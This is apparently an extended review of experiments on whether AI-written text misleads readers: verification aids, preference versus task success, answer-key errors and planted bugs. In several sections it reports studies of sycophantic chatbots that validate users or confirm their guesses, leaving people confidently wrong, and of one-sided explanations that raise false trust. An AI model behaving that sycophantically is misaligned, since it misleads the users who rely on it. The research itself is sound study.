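A study of written solutions gives some support to the prediction about easier checking. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to judge ten worked solutions each to school mathematics problems and to find the faulty step in any wrong solution. One group read ordinary text, and the others saw the same reasoning in an interactive format, such as a diagram linking each quantity to the next. Error detection was 85.6% with the diagram and 73.5% with plain text, and the average time per question was 57.9 seconds with the diagram and 64.7 with plain text.

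Readers therefore caught more errors with less work. But the instructions required everyone to look for mistakes, so the result shows that the format made checking more productive, not that readers chose to check more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study that comes closer to measuring that choice. People who had evidence at hand often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

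Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, made checking easy and left it optional. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions beside a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could open a web search with one click and could earn a small reward for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Over-reliance persisted. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, while 63 did so on none.

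How much people trusted chatbots in general predicted whether they checked an answer, but whether the answer was right did not, which is some evidence against the idea that readers weigh up each answer. However, readers made more visits to ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as the formula would predict. The researchers also removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, so the sample leaves out some of the most obvious effort-savers.

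However, visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions for their confusing search results and given the chatbot the most common misleading answer. Checking took little effort but was often ineffective, so the experiment is not decisive evidence against the view that a gap shows readers saving effort.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report a more difficult result for this view in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because their language model almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and were reminded of these terms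 at every question.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With stakes, people asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and were right more often, as the effort view predicts. But most of the AI's effect remained. With both AI and stakes, people answered about 76% of the questions wrongly and lost an average of 6 cents per question. They could have avoided the loss by writing "I don't know", which takes almost no effort.

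A mistaken belief about the AI could explain that choice, which saving effort alone cannot. In another of the experiments, which used the same payments, people with access to AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they had been right that often, answering would have earned them nearly 5 cents per question. They may therefore have responded sensibly to the payments while badly overestimating p. The wording of the answers or experience with chatbots that are usually right might have led them to overestimate it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

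### How a text changes the reader's costs

Someone who thinks that the text misleads readers can accept the cost-benefit account and still blame the text, because the text can affect every term in the formula except the payment, S. Confident writing can make readers overestimate p, well-hidden errors lower d, and a long or tangled argument raises c.

In the earlier example, a reader with a 50-cent bonus found a 15-second check worthwhile. Suppose a new version of the text hides its errors better, so that a check exposes only 25% of them. Checking is now worth 2.5 cents, or less than eight seconds of the reader's time. A reader who realizes this will stop checking and accept everything, and the false positive rate will rise from 25% to 100%. If the experimenter made the reader check anyway, the rate would rise only to 75%. The new version therefore caused the whole increase, 50 points by making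 errors harder to find and 25 by leading the reader to stop checking.

A text can also stop people from checking without making its errors harder to find. If readers come to believe that 95% of the answers are right when only 80% are, a check seems worth less than six seconds. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, which lets through any well-written mistake. A participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did not check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Explanations meant to help with checking can have the same effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), readers who got a model-written explanation relied on the AI more than those who had only the source document, and they missed errors as a result.

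Records of what readers do can help show whether they make more mistakes because they put in less effort or because the errors are harder to find. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, so their extra mistakes probably came from errors that were harder to find.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the chatbot's tone. Half of their participants saw answers rewritten with emojis and friendly phrases such as "Amazing question!". These participants agreed with wrong answers more often than those who saw the neutral wording, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.03) and their accuracy on those questions was not measurably lower. They did not check measurably less, so if the effect is real, the friendly wording changed what they concluded without changing how much effort they put into checking.

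## The view that only performance on a task counts

Most of the experiments on misleading text and saved effort ask readers to judge what they have read. Balepur and colleagues object that people usually want a model's help to do something, so experimenters should test whether a text helped by letting them try to do it. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that the value of advice lies in the consequences of the decisions people base on it, not in the text itself.

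This argument applies most easily to ratings, which record only how useful a text looks. It also applies, though less easily, to verdicts on correctness, because a reader can recognize that a text is right and still fail to use it. One plan in Balepur and colleagues' study told people to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of a bracelet. Someone counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14. The step was correct, so anyone who judged it correct would have been right. In a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent using the least helpful plans, most failures came from valid steps that the user carried out badly.

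### How the planning experiment worked

Balepur and colleagues collected 150 mathematics problems and 150 trivia questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the first tsar was born. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, and corrected faulty ones by hand. Four language models then wrote a total of 600 plans, two for each question, usually with two or three steps.

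The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons between plans and worked through plans 4,388 times. They were assigned plans at random, so each plan's results did not come mainly from people who liked it. Participants saw one step at a time and could use a calculator for mathematics or search Wikipedia for trivia. They could keep trying for 180 seconds, but only the first answer counted towards accuracy. They earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the 12 most accurate and fastest people each won another $50.

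Choosing a plan first might have changed how people worked. But a third of the participants didn't choose one, and those who kept their assigned plan did about as well as the others.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Each plan had only eight or nine users on average, so one plan could easily get more capable users by chance. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) gives the simplest version:

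P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Suppose strong users have a skill of 2 and weak users a skill of 0, while plan A has a difficulty of 1 and plan B a difficulty of 0. Strong users succeed 73% of the time with A and 88% with B, while weak users succeed 27% of the time with A and 50% with B. Plan B is better for both groups, but if eight of A's ten users are strong and only two of B's ten are, the expected averages are 64% for A and 58% for B. Item response theory can correct for this difference in skill because it estimates each person's skill from all the questions they attempted.

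Balepur and colleagues treat each question-plan pair as a separate test item. Both plans for a question share its difficulty, so any remaining difference between the items comes from the plans. They also estimate how sharply success on each item depends on skill, and count a plan as more helpful if people reach the right answer faster with it. They ignore time spent on failed attempts, since a slow failure might mean confusion or persistence.

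The model gives each person a single skill value for both accuracy and speed, which doesn't suit someone who is slow but careful, but the main result was the same when the researchers used accuracy, time or simple averages instead.

An experimenter also has to measure the right skill. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct abilities. A test taken without AI would therefore be a poor way to correct for skill at using AI. Balepur and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating skill from people's work with the plans.

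### How well preferences predicted success

For each question, Balepur and colleagues checked whether most participants had preferred the more helpful plan. They did the same for GPT-4o's preferences, six reward models, and a GPT-4o agent that worked through the plans itself. They counted a tie as half a correct choice, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Basis for choosing a plan | Mathematics | Trivia |
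|---|---|---|
| Participants' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's success with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

No method reached 63%. With 150 questions per subject, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so participants' preferences were not clearly better than guessing or clearly worse than GPT-4o's.

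Even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%, because the researchers had to identify the more helpful plan from only a few attempts at each. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time with one plan and 70% with the other, and nine people try each. The better plan would come out ahead only about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Data on speed would help, but by an unknown amount. Balepur and colleagues report that five runs of their statistical model always agreed on the winner, but all five used the same attempts. They could have tested how reliable the winners are by splitting the participants into two groups and checking whether both groups produced the same winners.

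Another of their checks avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to decide which plan in a pair was better. People might disagree about which plan is better and still know what works for them, in which case personalized models could close the gap. The researchers therefore compared how people did when they happened to receive the plan they had preferred and when they received the other one. Accuracy and speed rarely differed. But the comparison would also show no difference if the plans in most pairs were equally helpful, so it cannot prove that people are bad at recognizing large differences.

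Some differences seem to have been large. In one problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and people had to find the average number of three-point shots per game. Most people preferred a plan that subtracted the points from free throws and two-point shots from the total before dividing by the number of games. Only 30% of those who used that plan got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who used a plan that worked out the points per game first. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people chose the more familiar method. They found this example by reviewing the 129 questions on which most people had preferred the less helpful plan, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

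Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. They also favoured plans that repeated words from the question in trivia, and plans with less varied wording in mathematics. None of these features predicted success in mathematics, but shorter plans helped people in trivia. In mathematics, the measured features together explained about 12% of the variation in preferences and none of the variation in helpfulness. In trivia, they explained about 14% of the variation in preferences and 5% of the variation in helpfulness.

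The reward models' results suggest that training on preferences might reward plans partly for looking helpful. In trivia, all six models agreed with people's preferences more often (60–66%) than they picked the helpful plan. In mathematics, only two of the six showed this pattern.

### An earlier experiment on AI explanations

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had already argued for testing people on real decisions. Researchers often tested an AI system's explanations by asking people to predict what the system would decide. Buçinca and colleagues called this a proxy task, because users normally want to make a good decision of their own.

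Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both kinds of explanation.

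People preferred explanations that showed similar meals in the proxy task (62%), but explanations that listed ingredients in the decision task (63%). They also trusted the AI more with the list when they had to make the decision. Yet the list made them more likely to over-rely on the AI. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with similar meals.

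Their preference was less mistaken than this comparison suggests. When the AI was right, people were right 81% of the time with ingredients and 78% with similar meals, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the AI is right three-quarters of the time, overall accuracy is about 73% with ingredients and 74% with similar meals. The choice would have mattered more with a less accurate AI. Ratings also matched accuracy when the researchers compared explanations with none. People found the AI more helpful with explanations, and they were more accurate (74% against 68%).

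Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could skip the effort and accept the AI's answer. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. A preference can therefore depend on what the experimenter makes people do with a text.

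### Ratings before and after use

Participants in Balepur and colleagues' study chose a plan before using either one, so their preferences were predictions. One trivia plan failed because the search tool led people to an irrelevant page, which nobody could have predicted from the plan. The result may therefore show only that people are bad at predicting what will help them, not that they fail to recognize it afterwards.

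*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), an earlier study by a group that included Balepur, has the same limit. Forty-five students learned difficult English words with model-written memory aids, such as linking "benevolent" to a boss who gives employees benefits. Their ratings of the aids had almost no correlation with how many attempts they needed to learn the word (r = −0.06). But students rated an aid when they first saw it, after getting a word wrong, so they again didn't know yet whether it would work.

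Buçinca and colleagues asked for preferences after use. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) did the same with programmers in *The RealHumanEval*, giving 243 people 35 minutes to complete coding tasks, either alone or with one of several models. People rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful, at 3.3 out of 10, against 4.19 for the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Yet in the chat version, people finished tasks about 23% faster with the larger model (95% interval 3% to 39%). Its replies took about twice as long to appear, which may have annoyed people without slowing their work overall. Each person used only one model, so nobody could compare the two directly.

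In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced software developers working on 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and even after using them estimated that they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026), which ran the study, thinks newer tools probably do speed developers up, though its later data are unreliable. Even so, the mismatch between the estimated and measured times shows that people can use a tool for hours without noticing its effect on their speed.

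Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, examined what changes people's ratings of a model as they use it. They told 162 people that they would be working with the real model, a better one or a worse one, and asked for ratings before and after three tasks. Ratings rose when the model exceeded people's expectations and when people became more confident in working with it. The quality of the work did not predict the change in ratings.

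This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tasks included writing funny acronyms and another language model scored the results. Its scores correlated only modestly with those of human raters (about 0.3), though human raters agreed with one another no better. Such noisy scores could hide a real link between quality and ratings, but they carried some information, since better models' work did score higher.

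In each of these studies, people had used the AI but lacked some information they needed to judge its effect. The developers knew how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Liang and colleagues' shoppers later learned the outcome, and those who had used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings then rated it much lower. Their earlier ratings had no detectable correlation with how well they had shopped (p = 0.47), whereas early ratings of the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes did correlate with shopping success (p = 0.0005). Using a text therefore doesn't make people's ratings of it reliable if they can't see the result, and the reliability of early ratings also depends on the text.

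Ratings and performance can also move together, so a failure of ratings in one task doesn't mean they will fail in every other. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read GPT-4's summaries of court opinions understood the opinions better and gave their summaries higher ratings than people who read summaries from a legal website.

### What task success leaves out

Item response theory can adjust for differences in skill, and giving everyone the same tools makes a comparison fair, but the experiment still measures how well a text works for certain people with certain tools. With a better search engine, for example, the trivia plan that sent people to an irrelevant page might have been the more helpful of the two.

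People can also succeed without understanding. Someone asked for the country of an author's birth may find the wrong city in the right country and still give the correct answer. Balepur and colleagues let participants record an answer at each step but did not require it, so they could not always detect such mistakes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments with logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people with a language model's help scored about three points above a reference standard but overestimated their scores by about four points. Asking readers what they believe would reveal errors that a task score misses.

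A good result with a text in hand is also weak evidence of what the reader has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants. Those who had ChatGPT's help wrote better essays than those who did not, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how much they learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

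Access to AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who had access to AI while studying scored higher on a test without it, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. These students were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated that result. An experimenter who wants to measure learning therefore has to take the text away before testing people.

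Even when an experiment scores only performance, people's approval of a tool can bias the results by affecting which tasks are scored. In METR's later study, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

The choice of task also limits the conclusions. Balepur and colleagues told their models not to reveal answers, but a chatbot user would often just ask for the answer and then have to decide whether to believe it. A test of plans provides little evidence about that decision. The method works best when the reader's purpose is clear and the result can be checked, as when someone uses a chatbot to decide whether their symptoms need urgent care.

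Many texts are not meant to help with a task. People read about history out of curiosity or ask for a poem to enjoy. An experimenter could quiz the history readers, but the scores would measure performance on a task they never chose. Balepur and colleagues accept that helpfulness is hard to define for subjective tasks, and that preferences still matter even when helpfulness can be measured. In the vocabulary study, the researchers combined students' ratings with their learning results to decide which memory aids were best, partly because a bizarre or offensive aid might still help someone remember a word.

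## Where the right answers come from

An experimenter can score readers' verdicts, stated beliefs or completed tasks only if someone other than the reader knows the right answer. That person may be an annotator who had more time, an expert, or the experimenter who invented the problem. Any of them can be wrong, and an experimenter who uses a faulty answer key will count careful readers as mistaken.

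### Ratings without an answer key for readers

Naveed and Fain's study shows what an experimenter loses without such a key. They gave the same language model different standing instructions. In the "objective" version, they told it to put accuracy before agreement; in two others, they told it to agree with and validate the user; the default version had no special instructions. They tested all four on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the most agreeable with 8.7%.

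Two hundred people then used one of the versions to discuss three policy statements, such as one on whether a four-day working week should become standard. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. Trust was also lower with the objective version, at 3.73 compared with 4.26.

The accuracy figures measure the assistant's accuracy, not the readers', and there is no answer key for opinions about the four-day week. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of discussions with the default. Losing confidence was an improvement if their opinions were mistaken, but nobody can know whether they were.

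In a second study, 198 people used the assistants' feedback to revise emails. A language model graded the final emails, and there was no detectable difference in quality between the four groups. The grades measure the quality of the emails but not whether people came away believing something false. To measure that, an experimenter could have people discuss the TruthfulQA questions with each version and then score their own answers.

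### Rules that the experimenter invents

An experimenter who invents a problem knows the right answer for certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with mazes, and Liang and colleagues did it with products. Batista and Griffiths (2026) also used an invented problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* to study what people believe after talking to an agreeable chatbot.

The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are allowed. In this version, all three had to be even. The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot then showed them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

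Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned people to one of five chatbots. The first chose sequences that fitted the person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. The second chose sequences that contradicted the guess but followed the hidden rule, such as 2-8-14. The third took even numbers from a random list, regardless of the guess. The fourth was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about how to choose sequences, and the fifth was instructed to praise the person's thinking.

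| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot that praised people falls in the middle, with 11.8% of its users finding the rule. The default model's results are close to those of the chatbot that deliberately confirmed guesses.

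Batista and Griffiths had predicted this pattern from Bayes' rule, which describes how a consistent reasoner revises beliefs. Suppose that, after seeing 2-4-6, someone gives a 60% chance to "even numbers rising by two" and 40% to "any even numbers", and that one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. The person names the narrower rule and the chatbot picks an example to fit it. The person's belief in the narrower rule then becomes

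0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

and a second example of the same kind raises it to 99%. The person's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot ignored the guess when choosing examples. A random example from the true rule would have eliminated the narrower guess nine times in ten.

On average, people learn nothing from the chatbot's examples. If 60% of people name the narrower rule and 40% the broader one, and each gets an example drawn from the rule they named, their average belief in the narrower rule is still 60%. Each person just becomes surer of the rule they named.

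The chatbot that confirmed guesses was instructed to show only sequences that obeyed the hidden rule. Checking its examples against the rule would have turned up no errors, yet most of the people who saw them ended up with the wrong rule. The problem could be found only by checking the readers' beliefs against an answer key. The key also makes the drop in confidence meaningful here, unlike in the policy discussions, because it shows when people's rules are wrong, and people are better off doubting a wrong rule than being sure of it. The study compared people's confidence in their guesses with how often those guesses were right, but it did not measure approval.

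Some of the results are less certain than the answer key. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). If one in six of them also gave no final guess and would have failed, their discovery rate would still be about 25%, four times the default model's. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and contradicting chatbots (p = 0.143), though confidence did. A language model also judged which guesses matched the rule, so some may have been scored incorrectly.

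A more general weakness of invented rules is that people rarely have much at stake or much prior knowledge. Batista and Griffiths say they do not know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for political or social beliefs.

### Annotators with more time

For realistic reading material, experimenters often take the right answers from people who read the same text without a time limit. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) made the answer key this way for *QuALITY*, the source of Wen and colleagues' reading questions. They paid writers to read a whole passage and write questions with four options each. Three or five other people then read the passage and answered the questions, and the majority answer became the key. The researchers dropped questions that had no clear majority or that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, and kept about 88%.

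To test the key, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three for each question. The majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of easy questions but only 89.1% of hard ones, which experimenters tend to choose. Some mismatches will be the new readers' mistakes and others will be faults in the key.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) looked for such faults directly in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose between two answers to a hard QuALITY question after reading arguments from people who had read the story. The researchers used only questions on which all the untimed annotators had agreed, but the debaters still rated the official answer as arguable 10% of the time and as wrong or probably wrong another 3%. The researchers therefore estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%. The judges scored 84% when two debaters argued for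 opposite answers.

Suppose there are two options and a share e of the key's answers is wrong, with those faults unrelated to readers' mistakes. A reader whose true accuracy is a will then score

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If e is 7.5%, a reader who is actually right 90% of the time will score 84%, the same as Michael and colleagues' judges. Faults at this rate also shrink the measured difference between two groups of readers by 15%. Random faults in a key are therefore more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

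Errors in the answer key distort the false positive rate more when the model is accurate. Suppose a model is right on 95% of two-option questions and the key is wrong on 5%. Half of the answers that the key marks as wrong will then be right, and a perfect reader would have a measured false positive rate of 50%.

Faults in the answer key can also favour one model over another. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that errors in published keys pass unchanged into later test sets and into the data that developers use to train reward models. A model could learn a wrong answer from the same source as the key, and a reader who correctly rejected that answer would be marked wrong.

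Readers can also adapt to a faulty answer key. Michael and colleagues told judges to look for the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. On a badly written question, a judge could succeed by guessing what the writer had in mind, which is a different skill from finding the truth.

### Tests for programs

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, even though tests look more objective than annotators. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a hand check of APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues used for programming. The researchers examined one passing program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved, and 60 per cent of the programs were wrong. The model had made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so the share is probably lower when a model makes one attempt.

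If a wrong program passes all the tests, readers are marked right for accepting it and wrong for spotting the fault. This affects Wen and colleagues' error rates more than their false positive rates, which they calculated only from programs that failed at least one test. But the false positive rates therefore leave out wrong programs that passed every test, which may be the ones most likely to fool people.

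More tests can help. The AlphaCode researchers added tests to their own collection of problems by altering existing test inputs, and kept a new test only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. The share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4% after they increased the tests per problem from 12 to about 204 and removed poorly tested problems.

Tests can also reject programs that work. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real software projects, using tests that the projects' developers wrote. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of tasks that models often failed, which made up about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*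 after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

Developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may demand details that the task never mentions. An experimenter who used them as the answer key would then count a reader as misled for accepting a working program that failed them. The tests can also be too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted solutions from the 30 leading entries.

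### Experts

Experimenters rely on experts when neither a passage nor a test can show which answer is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. An experimenter can use these notes to check whether a reader who rejects a solution has found the real flaw. If only the verdict is scored, a reader who rejects a faulty proof because of a sound step gets credit, but may do no better on the next proof.

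Expert time is expensive, and experts do not always agree. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers found 34.1% of all tasks broken, while a researcher who worked with AI agents and made the final decision found 27.4%.

Answer keys in specialist subjects can also be unreliable. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of 1,047 answers to medical calculation questions. AI auditors flagged 26.6% as likely wrong, for reasons such as taking the wrong details from a case or combining them incorrectly. Physicians agreed with the auditors in all seven cases they reviewed, but seven cases are too few to rule out many false alarms among the rest.

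Land's method can reduce the number of answers that experts have to check. It uses item response theory, which Balepur and colleagues used to separate people's skill from the quality of a plan. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones, so an answer in the key is suspect if stronger models match it less often. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. An experimenter could apply the same check to readers, but a text that misleads the most skilled readers would produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to examine the flagged answers.

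### Natural and planted errors

An experimenter also has to decide where the wrong outputs come from. Wen and colleagues used natural errors, which their models made while trying to answer. People encounter these mistakes in ordinary use, but good models make few of them. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only about 12 wrong answers to 250 questions. To get more, an experimenter can select questions that the model gets wrong, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with film details, or plant errors in correct outputs.

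In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared planted and natural errors in programs ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The natural errors came from ordinary training data in which a rater had already noticed a clear problem.

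The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average, but planted errors are not always harder to find. The natural bugs were easy partly because the researchers knew only about errors that somebody had caught. Such a collection omits natural errors that everyone misses, like the hundreds that McAleese and colleagues' critics found in answers that raters had called flawless. A carelessly planted error, such as the path through a wall in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, may be much easier to spot than any of these.

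Planting errors gives the experimenter a known fault in every altered program. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about the quality of a critique when they had a description of the planted bug. But the program may also contain natural bugs that the description doesn't cover, and a reader who reports one may seem to have raised a false alarm. The alteration may also leave traces. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from untouched ones, and this was difficult for small models.

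### Selected errors in an experiment on explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used natural errors but fixed how often they appeared. They had DeepSeek R1 solve mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with known answers from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems, and the model's answer was wrong on four, so anyone who accepted every answer would have been right only half the time.

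The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but, the researchers hoped, not enough to solve the problem or verify the answer. They earned 25 cents for each correct verdict on top of a $3 payment. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the working that the model produced before answering
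- a short summary of that trace
- an explanation, written afterwards by another model, of why the answer was right
- arguments, also written afterwards, both for and against the answer

Participants in every group except the answer-only one also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This is a narrow measure of approval.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reader accuracy | Found it helpful |
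|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People found the one-sided argument helpful most often, but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. The reasoning trace tied for the highest accuracy, although people found it helpful least often.

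Palod and colleagues draw two conclusions that their figures do not support. The first is that traces, summaries and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and lowest, at 40.9%, with arguments on both sides. The second is that only the two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. The summaries and traces did so too, though the traces reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

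The differences in how often readers accepted wrong answers are also small for an experiment of this size. Each condition produced about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Half of those verdicts concerned the same two problems, which Palod and colleagues showed to every reader to make the conditions comparable. The result for two-sided arguments is promising, but confirming it would require more readers and more problems.

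The experiment mixed some readers who could check the model's answer with many who had to rely on the text. Before each problem, participants said whether they could solve it. In the answer-only group, those who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for everyone else.

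## Asking readers what they believe after reading

Palod and colleagues asked readers whether a model's answer was right. Readers can judge that correctly and still form a false belief, because a text can mislead without containing a false sentence.

Suppose a model writes that a drug "halved the risk" of a disease. In the trial, 2 in 10,000 people got the disease without the drug and 1 in 10,000 got it with the drug. Readers who rate the model's sentence as accurate are correct. But the model left out how rare the disease was, so many readers will probably imagine a large benefit. In fact, 10,000 people have to take the drug for one of them to avoid the disease.

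To find out what readers believe, an experimenter could ask, "If 10,000 people took this drug, how many would avoid the disease because of it?" The answer key says 1. Suppose the experimenter counts any answer above 10 as an overestimate and puts the question to three groups of similar readers, with these invented results:

| What readers saw | Rated the text accurate | Overestimated the benefit |
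|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the drug | not asked | 50% |
| "Halved the risk" | 92% | 85% |
| "Halved the risk, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000" | 93% | 20% |

Readers of the short version knew less about the drug's benefit than people who had read nothing, even though they did very well when judged by their verdicts on the text. The share who overestimated the benefit was 35 points higher with the short version than with no text, and 65 points higher than with the full version. An experimenter needs both comparisons because a text that leaves people no worse informed than before may still omit a fact that would have corrected them.

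### The advertising experiments

Researchers developed this method to study deceptive advertising. In *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) objected to judging an advertisement by whether its claims are true, because a false claim doesn't harm people who disbelieve it and a true claim can still cause a false belief. They describe an invented radio commercial that asks listeners if they are tired of sniffles, urges them to get through a winter without colds, and tells them to take a certain pill. The commercial clearly implies that the pill prevents colds but never states it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) likewise counts an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers.

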